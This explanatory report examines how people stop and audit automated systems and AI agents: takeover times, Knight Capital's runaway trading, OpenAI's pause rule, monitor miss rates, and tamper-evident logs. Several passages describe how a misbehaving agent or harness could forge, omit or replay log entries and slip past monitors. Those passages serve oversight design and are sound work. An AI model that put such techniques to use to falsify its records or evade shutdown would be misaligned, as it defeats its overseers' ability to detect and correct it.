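An average takeover time is a poor basis for a deadline. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than their group's mean, and that collisions are the outliers. Suppose a group's times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. A car that allowed 2.7 seconds would give 42 per cent of the drivers too little time. It would have to allow 6.6 seconds to give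 99 per cent of them enough.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that outcomes improve when drivers have some time to spare before taking over, but worsen when they have far more than they need. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The reviewers therefore favour a time limit that adapts to the driver and the situation.

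Most of these experiments used simulators and measured how quickly drivers acted, not how well. Taking over a plant or a set of software agents also involves much more than a first touch of the brake. The pumping station should therefore also check that its operators can correctly describe the state of the tank and pumps once the inflow has stopped. The five minutes it allows for the decision should be based on the slower results, including those from night shifts.

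### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the people at Knight Capital had the simple option of disconnecting their order router from the market. According to the SEC's order, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When customers' orders activated Power Peg, it kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had already filled the request. This turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

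Senior staff saw positions piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from because the account held positions from several sources. If all the unwanted positions, about $6.65 billion, had built up in that account at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, triggered by their profits and losses, but none for the router.

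In one attempt to fix the fault, the technology team undid the latest change, which is a natural thing to try. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, but this activated Power Peg on those servers too, so all eight were now faulty. The 97 e-mails sent before the market opened had contained the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody used them in the diagnosis.

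Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to a serious incident. The SEC said that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, while orders went out, they had to understand the fault or decide for themselves that they understood it too poorly to continue. Disconnecting was also a serious step, because the router usually handled about 1 per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

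A stopping rule for such a system should name a person on every shift who can use it without asking permission. It should also name a trigger that this person can see without knowing the cause, such as orders going out faster than customers send them in. The SEC noted that Knight lacked adequate controls to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. With such a rule, staff can stop the trading first and look for the cause afterward. Managers also have to accept some unnecessary stops, because staff who expect to be punished for a false alarm will wait until they are certain.

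### Stopping by default

OpenAI's 30-minute rule, announced on 18 August 2026, makes pausing the default when staff are uncertain whether a model has violated a critical security boundary. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine its actions and available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely violation, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively rule out a violation within 30 minutes.

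Knight kept trading while people investigated, whereas OpenAI's rule calls for a pause when people are uncertain. This should help most when the evidence is confusing, which is also when people are most likely to ask for a few more minutes.

Half an hour is still a long time to wait for a pause. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity, so an hour could pass between the first sign and the pause even if everyone met the targets. That may be quick enough for slow problems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and an early alert helps only if the people who receive it act on it.

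The rule also depends on someone carrying out the pause. If nobody answers the page, the activity continues, as it did at Knight. A stronger version would start a timer when the alert went out and automatically pause the activity when the timer ended, unless an authorised person had cancelled the pause.

False stops are the main drawback. Suppose one in 100,000 agent sessions is dangerous, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would flag nine dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the responders cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms within half an hour, they would still stop about 50 harmless sessions to catch the nine dangerous ones. They would also get used to false alarms and might start clearing alerts too readily.

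Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Let C be the cost of an unnecessary stop and H the harm that an immediate stop would prevent if the alarm is real. Stopping is the better choice when the chance q that the alarm is real satisfies:

q > C/(C + H)

Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of runaway trading. If an unnecessary disconnection would have cost $2 million, and investigating a real fault for another ten minutes would have cost $100 million, disconnecting was the better choice once the chance of a real fault exceeded 2 per cent. On a power grid with no working fallback, the cost of an unnecessary shutdown includes the cost of a blackout, and stopping by default could be the more dangerous policy. A good fallback makes the decision easier because it lowers the cost of shutting down unnecessarily.

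Smaller stops also reduce how much evidence an operator needs before acting. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. An operator who can pause one agent for ten minutes may be willing to act on much weaker evidence than one who can only stop everything. A smaller stop is safe only if it covers everything the agent has started.

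OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused great expense and delays to its research, and that monitoring takes about 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. These burdens come from the wider safety effort, which also included a two-week pause in some training, so they do not show how much the 30-minute rule alone contributed.

### Shutdown without a human decision

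OpenAI intends to make some shutdowns automatic. Axios quotes its goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and Digital Trends describes a 2 September letter to members of Congress that states the same aim. With such procedures in place, the 30-minute rule would mainly cover cases where a short delay is tolerable.

Bainbridge had made a similar distinction for industrial plants. If shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures in between, operators can gain time with a few actions they have practised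 until they can do them without thinking.

Automatic shutdown avoids waiting for a person to decide, but it works only if the detector catches the problem. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, 12 in only some runs, and 20 in none, so an automatic stop connected to it would have reliably responded to only eight. People therefore still need a way to stop the system when the monitor misses an attack, although they will have even less practice at it once the automatic stop handles the ordinary cases.

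### Do drills improve the response to a real emergency?

Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by having them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by training them on a simulator where that is impossible. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training.

Practice helps people respond to an event they have just rehearsed. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers who took over for the second time in an experiment were on average a second faster than the first time. But the improvement may not carry over to other events. In the 747 simulator, seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. These seven did no better than the others on any of the three instrument faults. Casner and colleagues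 suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is still a reason to vary the faults in drills instead of repeating the same one every month.

Most studies of emergency exercises don't measure performance in a real emergency. Skryabina and colleagues' 2017 review of exercises for health emergencies found reported gains in participants' knowledge and confidence, and exercises exposed gaps in plans. The review found much less evidence that organisations then responded better in real emergencies. Confidence matters because someone who doubts their authority may hesitate to stop the AI, but a confident operator can still dismiss a real alarm or take over badly.

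An organisation can hold a drill and learn too little from it, as Knight did in October 2011. It ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and on the Monday one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate price quotes, which lost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. But according to the SEC, it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and less than ten months later the router sent some.

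The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission routinely tracks how well nuclear plant staff decide under pressure. Its drill and exercise performance indicator is the percentage of required actions that staff perform accurately and on time over eight quarters. Staff must classify the emergency, notify the authorities outside the plant and recommend measures to protect the public, such as evacuation, usually within 15 minutes each. A plant that falls below 90 per cent receives closer attention from the regulator.

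This is better evidence than a questionnaire about confidence because it records what people did and when. Real emergencies also count towards the percentage, but they are rare, so nearly all of it comes from drills and exercises. A good score shows that staff can make these decisions in the scenarios their plant rehearses, but not whether the shutdown equipment works or the public would be protected. Combining the actions can also hide a weakness. A plant that gets all 70 notifications right but ten of its 30 classifications wrong still scores 90 per cent.

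The pumping station could better estimate how operators perform in real emergencies by studying their responses to minor alarms, which are genuine but leave plenty of time to act. Half the shifts could start practising with varied instrument faults three months before the other half. If the trained shifts then checked a second instrument more often and stopped the pumps sooner during real alarms, that would be some evidence that the drills had changed what people do outside them. Minor alarms are still easier to handle than a nearly full tank at night, so a small improvement would be weak evidence about the worst case. If the trained shifts did no better, the station would have good reason to change the training or rely on the high-level cut-off instead of the operator.

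## What can a tamper-evident log show about a shutdown?

To find out whether trained shifts stop the pumps sooner, the pumping station needs a reliable record of when each alarm sounded and when each stop took effect. That record may reflect badly on the people who keep it. A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes or deletions, but it can't prevent them. According to Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, stopping a dishonest keeper of digital records from altering or destroying them is impractical, so the aim is to make sure that somebody notices.

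### Fingerprints in a chain

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short, fixed-length number that serves as its fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit of the data gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

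In a hash chain, the logging program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint, so a change to one entry affects every fingerprint after it. A toy version that can be checked by hand starts with a fingerprint of 1. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's time in seconds and keeps the last three digits. The table applies this method to a drill in which the stop panel took four minutes instead of one to cut off the AI, so the inflow ended a minute after the 12-minute deadline.

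| Entry | Time | Event | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint if entry 4 says 8:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00 | Technician freezes the gauge's signal | 007 | 007 |
| 2 | 2:00 | Operator acknowledges the alarm | 169 | 169 |
| 3 | 7:00 | Operator presses the stop button | 603 | 603 |
| 4 | 11:00 | AI loses access to the pumps | 881 | 701 |
| 5 | 13:00 | Backup controller has stopped the inflow | 947 | 687 |
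| 6 | 20:00 | Technician releases the gauge's signal | 829 | 009 |
| 7 | 26:00 | Both gauges rise in a test run | 363 | 623 |
| 8 | 30:00 | Supervisor returns control to the AI | 341 | 161 |

For entry 4, the sum is 7 × 603 + 660 = 4,881, which leaves 881.

Suppose the contractor who maintains the panel later changes the cut-off time from 11:00 to 8:00. The drill still fails, but the backup controller now seems to have caused the delay, and the station would repair the wrong equipment. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 701 for entry 4, but the log has 881, so the check fails. If the contractor replaces 881 with 701, entry 4 passes, but the check fails at entry 5, where the fingerprint should now be 687. To pass the audit, the contractor has to recompute every fingerprint from entry 4 to entry 8. The log is then consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of the original last fingerprint,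 341, can detect the edit.

The toy function is too weak for real use. If the contractor also moved entry 5 to 17:20, its value would return to 947 and every later value would match again. With SHA-256, nobody could calculate a second change that cancels out the first.

### Signatures and stolen keys

The logging computer signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key. A contractor without the secret key could not sign the new fingerprint, 161. But an administrator at the station might have the key, and so might an intruder or a misbehaving agent that has taken over the logging computer.

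*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposed a defence against the intruder. The logging computer starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. After each entry, it runs the key through a one-way function, keeps the result as its new key and destroys the old one. The intruder finds only the current key and can't work back to earlier ones, so can't forge earlier entries. The intruder can still delete them, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion. Special opening and closing entries stop anyone from passing off a shortened log as complete.

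If an intruder took over the station's logging computer six minutes into the drill, this scheme would protect entries 1 and 2. Entry 4 would contain whatever the intruder wanted, because no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover. This is a serious limitation for shutdowns because an emergency may begin with a takeover, and the entries about the stop would then be written after it.

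Schneier and Kelsey note that the problem disappears if a reliable connection sends each entry to the trusted computer as soon as it is written. That would be easy for eight entries, provided the shutdown does not cut the log's connection along with the AI's. Preventing deletion altogether requires something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

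An auditor who only wants to check the cut-off should not need the whole log. In a Merkle tree, the program hashes each entry separately, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single fingerprint, called the root, remains. Checking entry 4 of eight takes the entry and three other fingerprints:

1. The auditor hashes entry 4 and combines the result with the fingerprint of entry 3.
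2. The auditor combines that with the fingerprint of the pair made up of entries 1 and 2.
3. The auditor combines that with the fingerprint of entries 5 to 8, which should give the root.

If the result matches a root that the auditor already holds, entry 4 was in the log in exactly this form. Doubling the length of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 fingerprints. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach produced proofs of 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have required 800 megabytes.

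The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Its specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, also describes how to prove that a log has grown without changing its older entries. Suppose the auditor received the root just after the cut-off, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight, the auditor needs only one more fingerprint, which covers entries 5 to 8, to check the new root. Combining that fingerprint with the old root must give the new root, and it won't if anybody has changed entry 4 in the meantime. Other lengths can take a few more fingerprints. For example, going from three entries to seven takes four.

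### Lodging the latest fingerprint elsewhere

The contractor's complete rebuild of the log passes every check that uses only the log. The station therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control before anyone has a reason to change the entries. Sending it to the auditor at the end of the drill would be enough, and would not reveal the log's contents.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions to measure what each layer of protection adds. A hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry could expose them. Sealing the entries in Merkle trees, 100 at a time, caught the tampering at all ten. Neither layer caught forks, in which the log splits into two versions that are each consistent, but fingerprints stored externally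 caught all ten forks tested.

The station could fork its log, sending its insurer the version that ends in 341 and the regulator the one that ends in 161. Both logs would pass, and the recipients would find out only if they compared fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach therefore have auditors exchange the signed fingerprints they receive. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem outside their specification and say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Schneier and Kelsey instead have several computers enter one another's fingerprints in their own logs, so that rewriting one log means rewriting the others.

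Bindschaedler and colleagues think write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that parties who already trust the same timestamping service or public log can use that. They recommend a public blockchain only when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. They estimate that lodging a fingerprint after every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network. An eight-entry drill would not fill a batch of 100, so the pumping station should instead lodge its fingerprints at fixed times and immediately after every cut-off.

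Somebody also has to read the log. Salem's printout showed the first failed shutdown, but the company overlooked it until after the second.

### What an intact log can get wrong

If the clock in the device that records the cut-off runs three minutes slow, the device will log an 8:03 cut-off as 8:00. This is the same false time the contractor wanted, and the log will pass every check. Similarly, a tamper-evident log of the gauge at Buncefield would have preserved its readings of a steady level while the tank filled.

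The outside party can help check the log's times by returning a signed receipt, stamped with its own time, for each fingerprint it receives. The station adds these receipts to the log. An entry that gives the time as 8:00 but follows a receipt stamped 10:30 must be wrong, because its fingerprint depends on a receipt that did not exist at 8:00. The receipts help show when an entry was added, not when the event happened, so a device that reports the cut-off late can still mislead the auditor.

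A log may also omit events. In an example from Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and contains three e-mails, but the company's mail gateway, a separate system, shows four from the same account. Zhao proves that if the audited party could have added a forbidden action without changing any record outside its control, no reliable rule lets an auditor conclude that it complied. Signing the log does not help, because the missing action changes none of the signed entries.

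A log can more easily show that a shutdown failed than that it worked. For example, a single logged command from the AI that reached the pumps at 11:30 refutes the claim that the AI lost control of them at 11:00. Supporting that claim requires a record of every command that reached the pumps, kept by something other than the AI. Even that record covers only the pumps, so it would not show a program that the AI had started on an unlogged machine.

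### Gaps, heartbeats and a second record

If each log entry has a sequence number, deleting one leaves a gap. The checking program in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling and logging what agents do, reports these gaps separately from altered entries. But an event that was never logged leaves no gap, because it was never given a number.

Heartbeats are routine log entries made at fixed intervals, so a gap between them makes it noticeable when the recorder has stopped writing. With one every ten seconds, the 13-minute shutdown should contain 78, and a two-minute outage would leave 12 missing. A basic heartbeat proves only that the recorder was running, so it is more useful to include the flow meter's reading, which also shows what was happening to the inflow.

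The strongest remedy is a second record that the AI cannot write to. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested one for software agents. An agent's harness is the program that passes messages between the AI model and its tools, and it usually writes the only record of what happened. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The check on the harness's own hash chain passed all 28 falsified records.

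Their second record is made outside the harness, at two points that the harness has to use. At one point, every exchange with the model is logged, and at the other, every process started and every file changed. Comparing the two records in both directions reveals events missing from the harness's record and entries for events that never happened. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, this caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also revealed that a widely used harness had dropped some of the model's tool requests from its record in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted. Careful reading could not replace the comparison, since the AI model that Dai and colleagues rate as the best reader detected only about half of the alterations in another set of records.

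In the hardest test, the harness changed a failed result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the log of messages also contained the false pass. The log of processes had independently recorded that the program failed. It revealed the false pass in all 11 runs that had one, much as a flow meter would reveal a frozen gauge.

The comparison also had a weakness that let an attacker who knew the rules succeed by reusing a genuine sentence from the record. The researchers fixed this by allowing each sentence to match only once. A shutdown record needs the same precaution. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse a genuine "stop confirmed" message from an earlier drill as evidence that a later shutdown worked.

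None of these runs lasted more than seven minutes or involved a shutdown. The method still seems particularly useful for shutdowns, because an agent's own log gets no new entries whether the agent has stopped or has only stopped logging. A record of model calls and running processes can show which happened, as long as the agent can't bypass it. In the test with fixed rules, the only route out of each agent's environment led through the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

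### The contents of a shutdown record

Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the rule, the events and period it covers, the records needed and who writes each one, and how to reach a verdict. For the pumping station, the claim might be that the inflow stopped within 12 minutes of the freeze and that no command from the AI reached the pumps after the cut-off. If the flow meter's record is lost, the claim is undecidable. The auditor should say which record is missing, and the station should not count the drill as a pass.

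| What to record | Who or what writes it | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Drill plan and pass criterion, lodged beforehand | Drill designer | Nobody moved the deadline afterwards |
| Versions of the AI, its prompt, its permissions and the backup | The system that installs them | Whether the result still applies after an update |
| Level, flow and pump speed throughout | Instruments the AI does not use | Starting conditions and when the inflow ended |
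| Start and end of the simulated fault | Technician's test device | When the clock should start; whether the gauge works again |
| Alarm, acknowledgement and decision, with names | Alarm system and stop panel | Time taken by each person, and their authority |
| Stop command sent and received | Stop panel and pump controller, separately | Where the command was delayed or lost |
| Every command that reaches the pumps, including refused ones | Pump controller | Whether the AI kept any control |
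| Start of the backup and the readings it started with | Backup controller | Whether it took over correctly |
| Restored equipment and approval to restart | A second person and the login service | Whether the protection is back in place, and who allowed the restart |

For software agents, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight fields per log entry. Five separately record the action the agent proposed, the rule applied, the human approval, the command that ran and the change it caused. The other three identify the information the agent used, its software versions and any agent that delegated the task. Recording an order separately from its effect also matters for a shutdown. At Buncefield, such a log would have recorded a press of the red button but no valve movement.

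A logged approval does not always show that a person authorised the action. In Zhao's example, a user clicks to confirm an e-mail in the agent's chat window, but the company's authorisation server has no matching permission. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so it does not establish that anyone authorised the message. For the same reason, a restart approval should come from a system that the AI cannot write to. Even an approval from such a system does not show what the person understood when giving it.

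### The recorder in an automated car

Cars already have a standard record of handovers between a machine and a person. UN Regulation No 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input. It requires a data storage system for automated driving, which records when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or stops the car because the driver has not responded. Each entry has a time and, where relevant, a reason.

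The data is mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, according to a report of a UN working party published by GlobalAutoRegs. Investigators may also use it to settle liability, but because that was not the main aim, the list of recorded events is short. The log can show that the system issued a takeover request four seconds before a crash, but not why the request came so late.

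A separate device, the event data recorder, stores physical details of a crash such as speed and braking. If a sensor is not working because it has failed, the rules published on EUR-Lex require the recorder to store that fact. The same rule would help at the pumping station, but it would not catch a frozen gauge that still sends believable numbers.

Regulation 157 requires protection against manipulation but does not prescribe hash chains or an outside party. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for fully automated driving that also require a data storage system, with the data available for oversight. A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

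### Agent logs and their cost

Recent proposals for agent logs include more elaborate protection than the car recorder has. *NovaFabric* (2026), for example, seals the record of a whole agent run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle tree. But there is no agreed list of events for agents to log, as there is for cars. The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

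A shutdown record names operators, so keeping it permanently conflicts with their privacy. *aiAuthZ* addresses this with a method for erasing an old entry's contents while keeping its fingerprint, so the chain of entries still passes its checks.

The extra processing time is not a good reason to do without such a log. *AuditWeave* (2026), another proposal, recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, though it took 93 times as long per event as a program that added events to a list in memory.

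| System | Measured cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach's prototype | 1,750 entries a second on one core | 10,500 with signing moved elsewhere |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry | 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging |
| *AuditWeave* | About 22 microseconds per entry | 93 times as long as adding to a list |
| Dai and colleagues' second record | 2.78 times the size of the records it checks | 1.08 times if stored without repeated copies |

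A call to an AI model typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. That is at least 200 times as long as *Agent Flight Recorder* or *AuditWeave* typically takes to record an entry, and well above the roughly 0.6 milliseconds that Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed. The slowest 1 per cent of entries in *Agent Flight Recorder* took about 30 milliseconds because the program was preparing a fingerprint to store externally, but it could do that in the background.

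If the stop panel waits for the log to confirm an entry, a slow log server can delay the shutdown and a failed one can block it. The panel should cut off the AI first and keep its own copy of the entry until the server is back. The station should run one of its drills with the log server switched off.

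## What do independent supervision and certification add?

Staff at the pumping station can log their drills accurately and still choose easy ones. Suppose the station's hazard analysis lists 20 scenarios, and the staff suspect that the fallback fails in four of them. If they choose which scenarios to rehearse, they can avoid those four and pass every drill for years. If an outside supervisor draws three scenarios at random, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one of the four is included. With five, the chance is 72 per cent.

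The supervisor should also choose the date, because a station that knows it in advance can put its best operator on shift and service the cut-off the week before. Someone at the station still has to know, so that the drill does not coincide with a storm or a repair. That person may postpone the drill, provided the log records the reason and the same scenario runs later. Otherwise the station could postpone drills to avoid the scenarios it expects to fail.

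During the drill, one witness should stand at the panel and another at the tank. The witnesses need the authority to fail the station without its manager's agreement. Their report should go straight to someone who can take the AI out of service until the station repairs any fault they find.

Someone also has to pay the witnesses. If the station does, a supervisor who fails it may lose the next contract.

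### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much this conflict of interest matters and tested a remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must send the state regulator a yearly emissions audit. The rules already included two safeguards: an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report.

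But each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, about $480, for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would cost around 40,000 rupees. At the prices factories paid, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system.

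| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineers from independent colleges, who repeat 20 per cent of the readings without notice |
| What the auditor gains from accuracy | Nothing direct | Higher pay in the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most |

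Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for dust in boiler smoke. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent of the readings were over the limit. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of readings were falsely reported as meeting the standard. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

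About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. This result is less secure than the one about false reports. The average depends heavily on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, and that the dirtiest factories cleaned up most because the regulator punishes them most severely.

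The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered, because the factories received all of it together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. A regulator that copied only the central payment could not count on the same results. The threat of punishment may matter too, since Gujarat's regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the factories at least once in the year before the experiment.

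Repeat checks would also work for drills. If an auditor falsifies ten drill reports and a second auditor checks each with a probability of 20 per cent, the second auditor has an 89 per cent chance of checking at least one of them. But a drill repeated ten days later may not show that the first report was false, because the station may have repaired the cut-off in the meantime. The second auditor should therefore examine the instrument records that the station lodged on the day of the original drill, and repeat some drills without notice to see whether they give the same result.

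### Performance during inspections

Even an honest supervisor can get a misleading result, because people may work differently when someone is watching. Researchers can measure this in American hospitals. According to AcademyHealth, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, inspects them without notice every 18 to 36 months. Each inspection takes a week, employees know it is happening, and hospitals often train them for it.

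Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the other weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks, with a plausible range of about 25 to 540. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent in inspection weeks.

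To see whether chance could explain the overall drop, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real drop was larger than 99.5 per cent of the drops they got with shuffled dates. They could not say what the staff had done differently, and they found no significant change in the other outcomes they measured, such as a common hospital infection.

Inspectors saw a slightly better hospital than most patients get, but the effect is less than 2 per cent of the death rate, too small to make inspections worthless. The effect could be larger at the pumping station, because an operator's response to an alarm may depend more on vigilance than a hospital's overall death rate does.

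Signing in at the gate alerts staff to a supervisor's surprise visit. It would be better for the supervisor to freeze the gauge's signal remotely, through a device that a technician installed weeks before, with one staff member at the tank to abort the drill if necessary. The supervisor can also compare response times in the drill with those for ordinary alarms. If operators are slower when nobody is watching, the time budget should use the slower times. Being watched affects operators more than equipment, although someone may clean a seized float before an inspection and so hide the fault.

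### What a certificate for a component covers

Suppose the pumping station buys a float switch with a certificate for safety integrity level 3, which requires a PFD below 0.001. IEC 61508, the standard behind these levels, does not require a certificate or specify what one should contain. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from a British industry group, points out that anyone can issue one. In some countries a national body accredits certifiers by checking their competence and impartiality. Accreditation is voluntary. The Association has seen good certificates from unaccredited certifiers, and it accepts that mistakes also happen under accreditation.

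The standard requires a safety manual, which describes how the device can fail and how to install, maintain and test it. Anyone relying on a certificate has to compare both it and the manual with the equipment on site.

| What a good certificate identifies | What the pumping station should check |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software versions | Whether these are the versions on the tank |
| The safety function assessed | Whether the assessor examined it as a high-level switch |
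| The parts of the standard applied | Whether the assessment covered the switch's software, if it has any |
| The highest level the device can support | What level the whole cut-off reaches |
| The safety manual and its revision | Whether technicians install and test the switch as the manual requires |
| Dates of issue and expiry | Whether the certifier has checked the manufacturer since |

An integrity level applies to a whole safety function, so the station can't determine it from a component's certificate. If the float switch, the relay and the pumps' power switch each have a PFD of 0.0008 with yearly tests, each is good enough for level 3, but their combined PFD of 0.0024 is only good enough for level 2. If the station tests them every five years instead, the total rises to 0.012 and the cut-off drops to level 1, although all three certificates are still valid. The 61508 Association's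 *The 61508 Installers Hymn sheet* (2023) warns that this is not unusual when people combine "SIL 3" parts. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology's web page *Certification* also says that the whole loop needs its own analysis.

The figures are also uncertain. The 61508 Association says that failure rates can be predicted only to within an order of magnitude, and the data on a certificate may describe the best case. If all three parts had failure rates ten times those on their certificates, the cut-off would have a PFD of 0.024 even with yearly tests.

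Detailed assessments include such limits. The assessors of a Pepperl+Fuchs standstill controller found the device suitable for level 2 on its own, but said that its failure rates only "in part" determine whether a complete safety function is suitable. TÜV SÜD (2019), a German testing and certification group that Siemens hired to certify safety-related equipment, wrote a 16-page report with separate conditions for how customers apply the equipment, put it into service and run it. A customer who ignores these conditions still owns a certified product, but no longer uses it in the way the certifier assessed. The missing padlock at Buncefield was a fault of this kind.

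A certificate can also go out of date without anyone withdrawing it. One that records a single examination of a design may have no expiry date. If it was issued several years ago, the 61508 Association advises buyers to ask what checks the certifier has made since. If there have been none, buyers have no assurance that the manufacturer still follows the practices the certifier saw. A software update can make a certificate out of date immediately, because a certificate for version 2.1 provides no evidence about version 2.2.

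The Association calls certification "neither sufficient nor necessary" for showing that a device is free of design faults. Engineers can build a device from uncertified parts, justify the design themselves and collect data on how it performs. For a small program that cuts the pumps' power, this justification and data may be better evidence than a certificate for a much larger product.

### Reviewing the whole system

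A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. For the pumping station, the main claim might be that the tank will not overflow if the AI sets the wrong pump speed. The argument could be that either of two separate routes can stop the pumps in time on its own. The evidence would be proof tests, timed drills and the map of shared dependencies.

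A reviewer can challenge any step of this argument. For example, the same contractor maintains both routes, so the claim that they are separate needs more support. The float switch's certificate is still useful, but only as evidence for one step.

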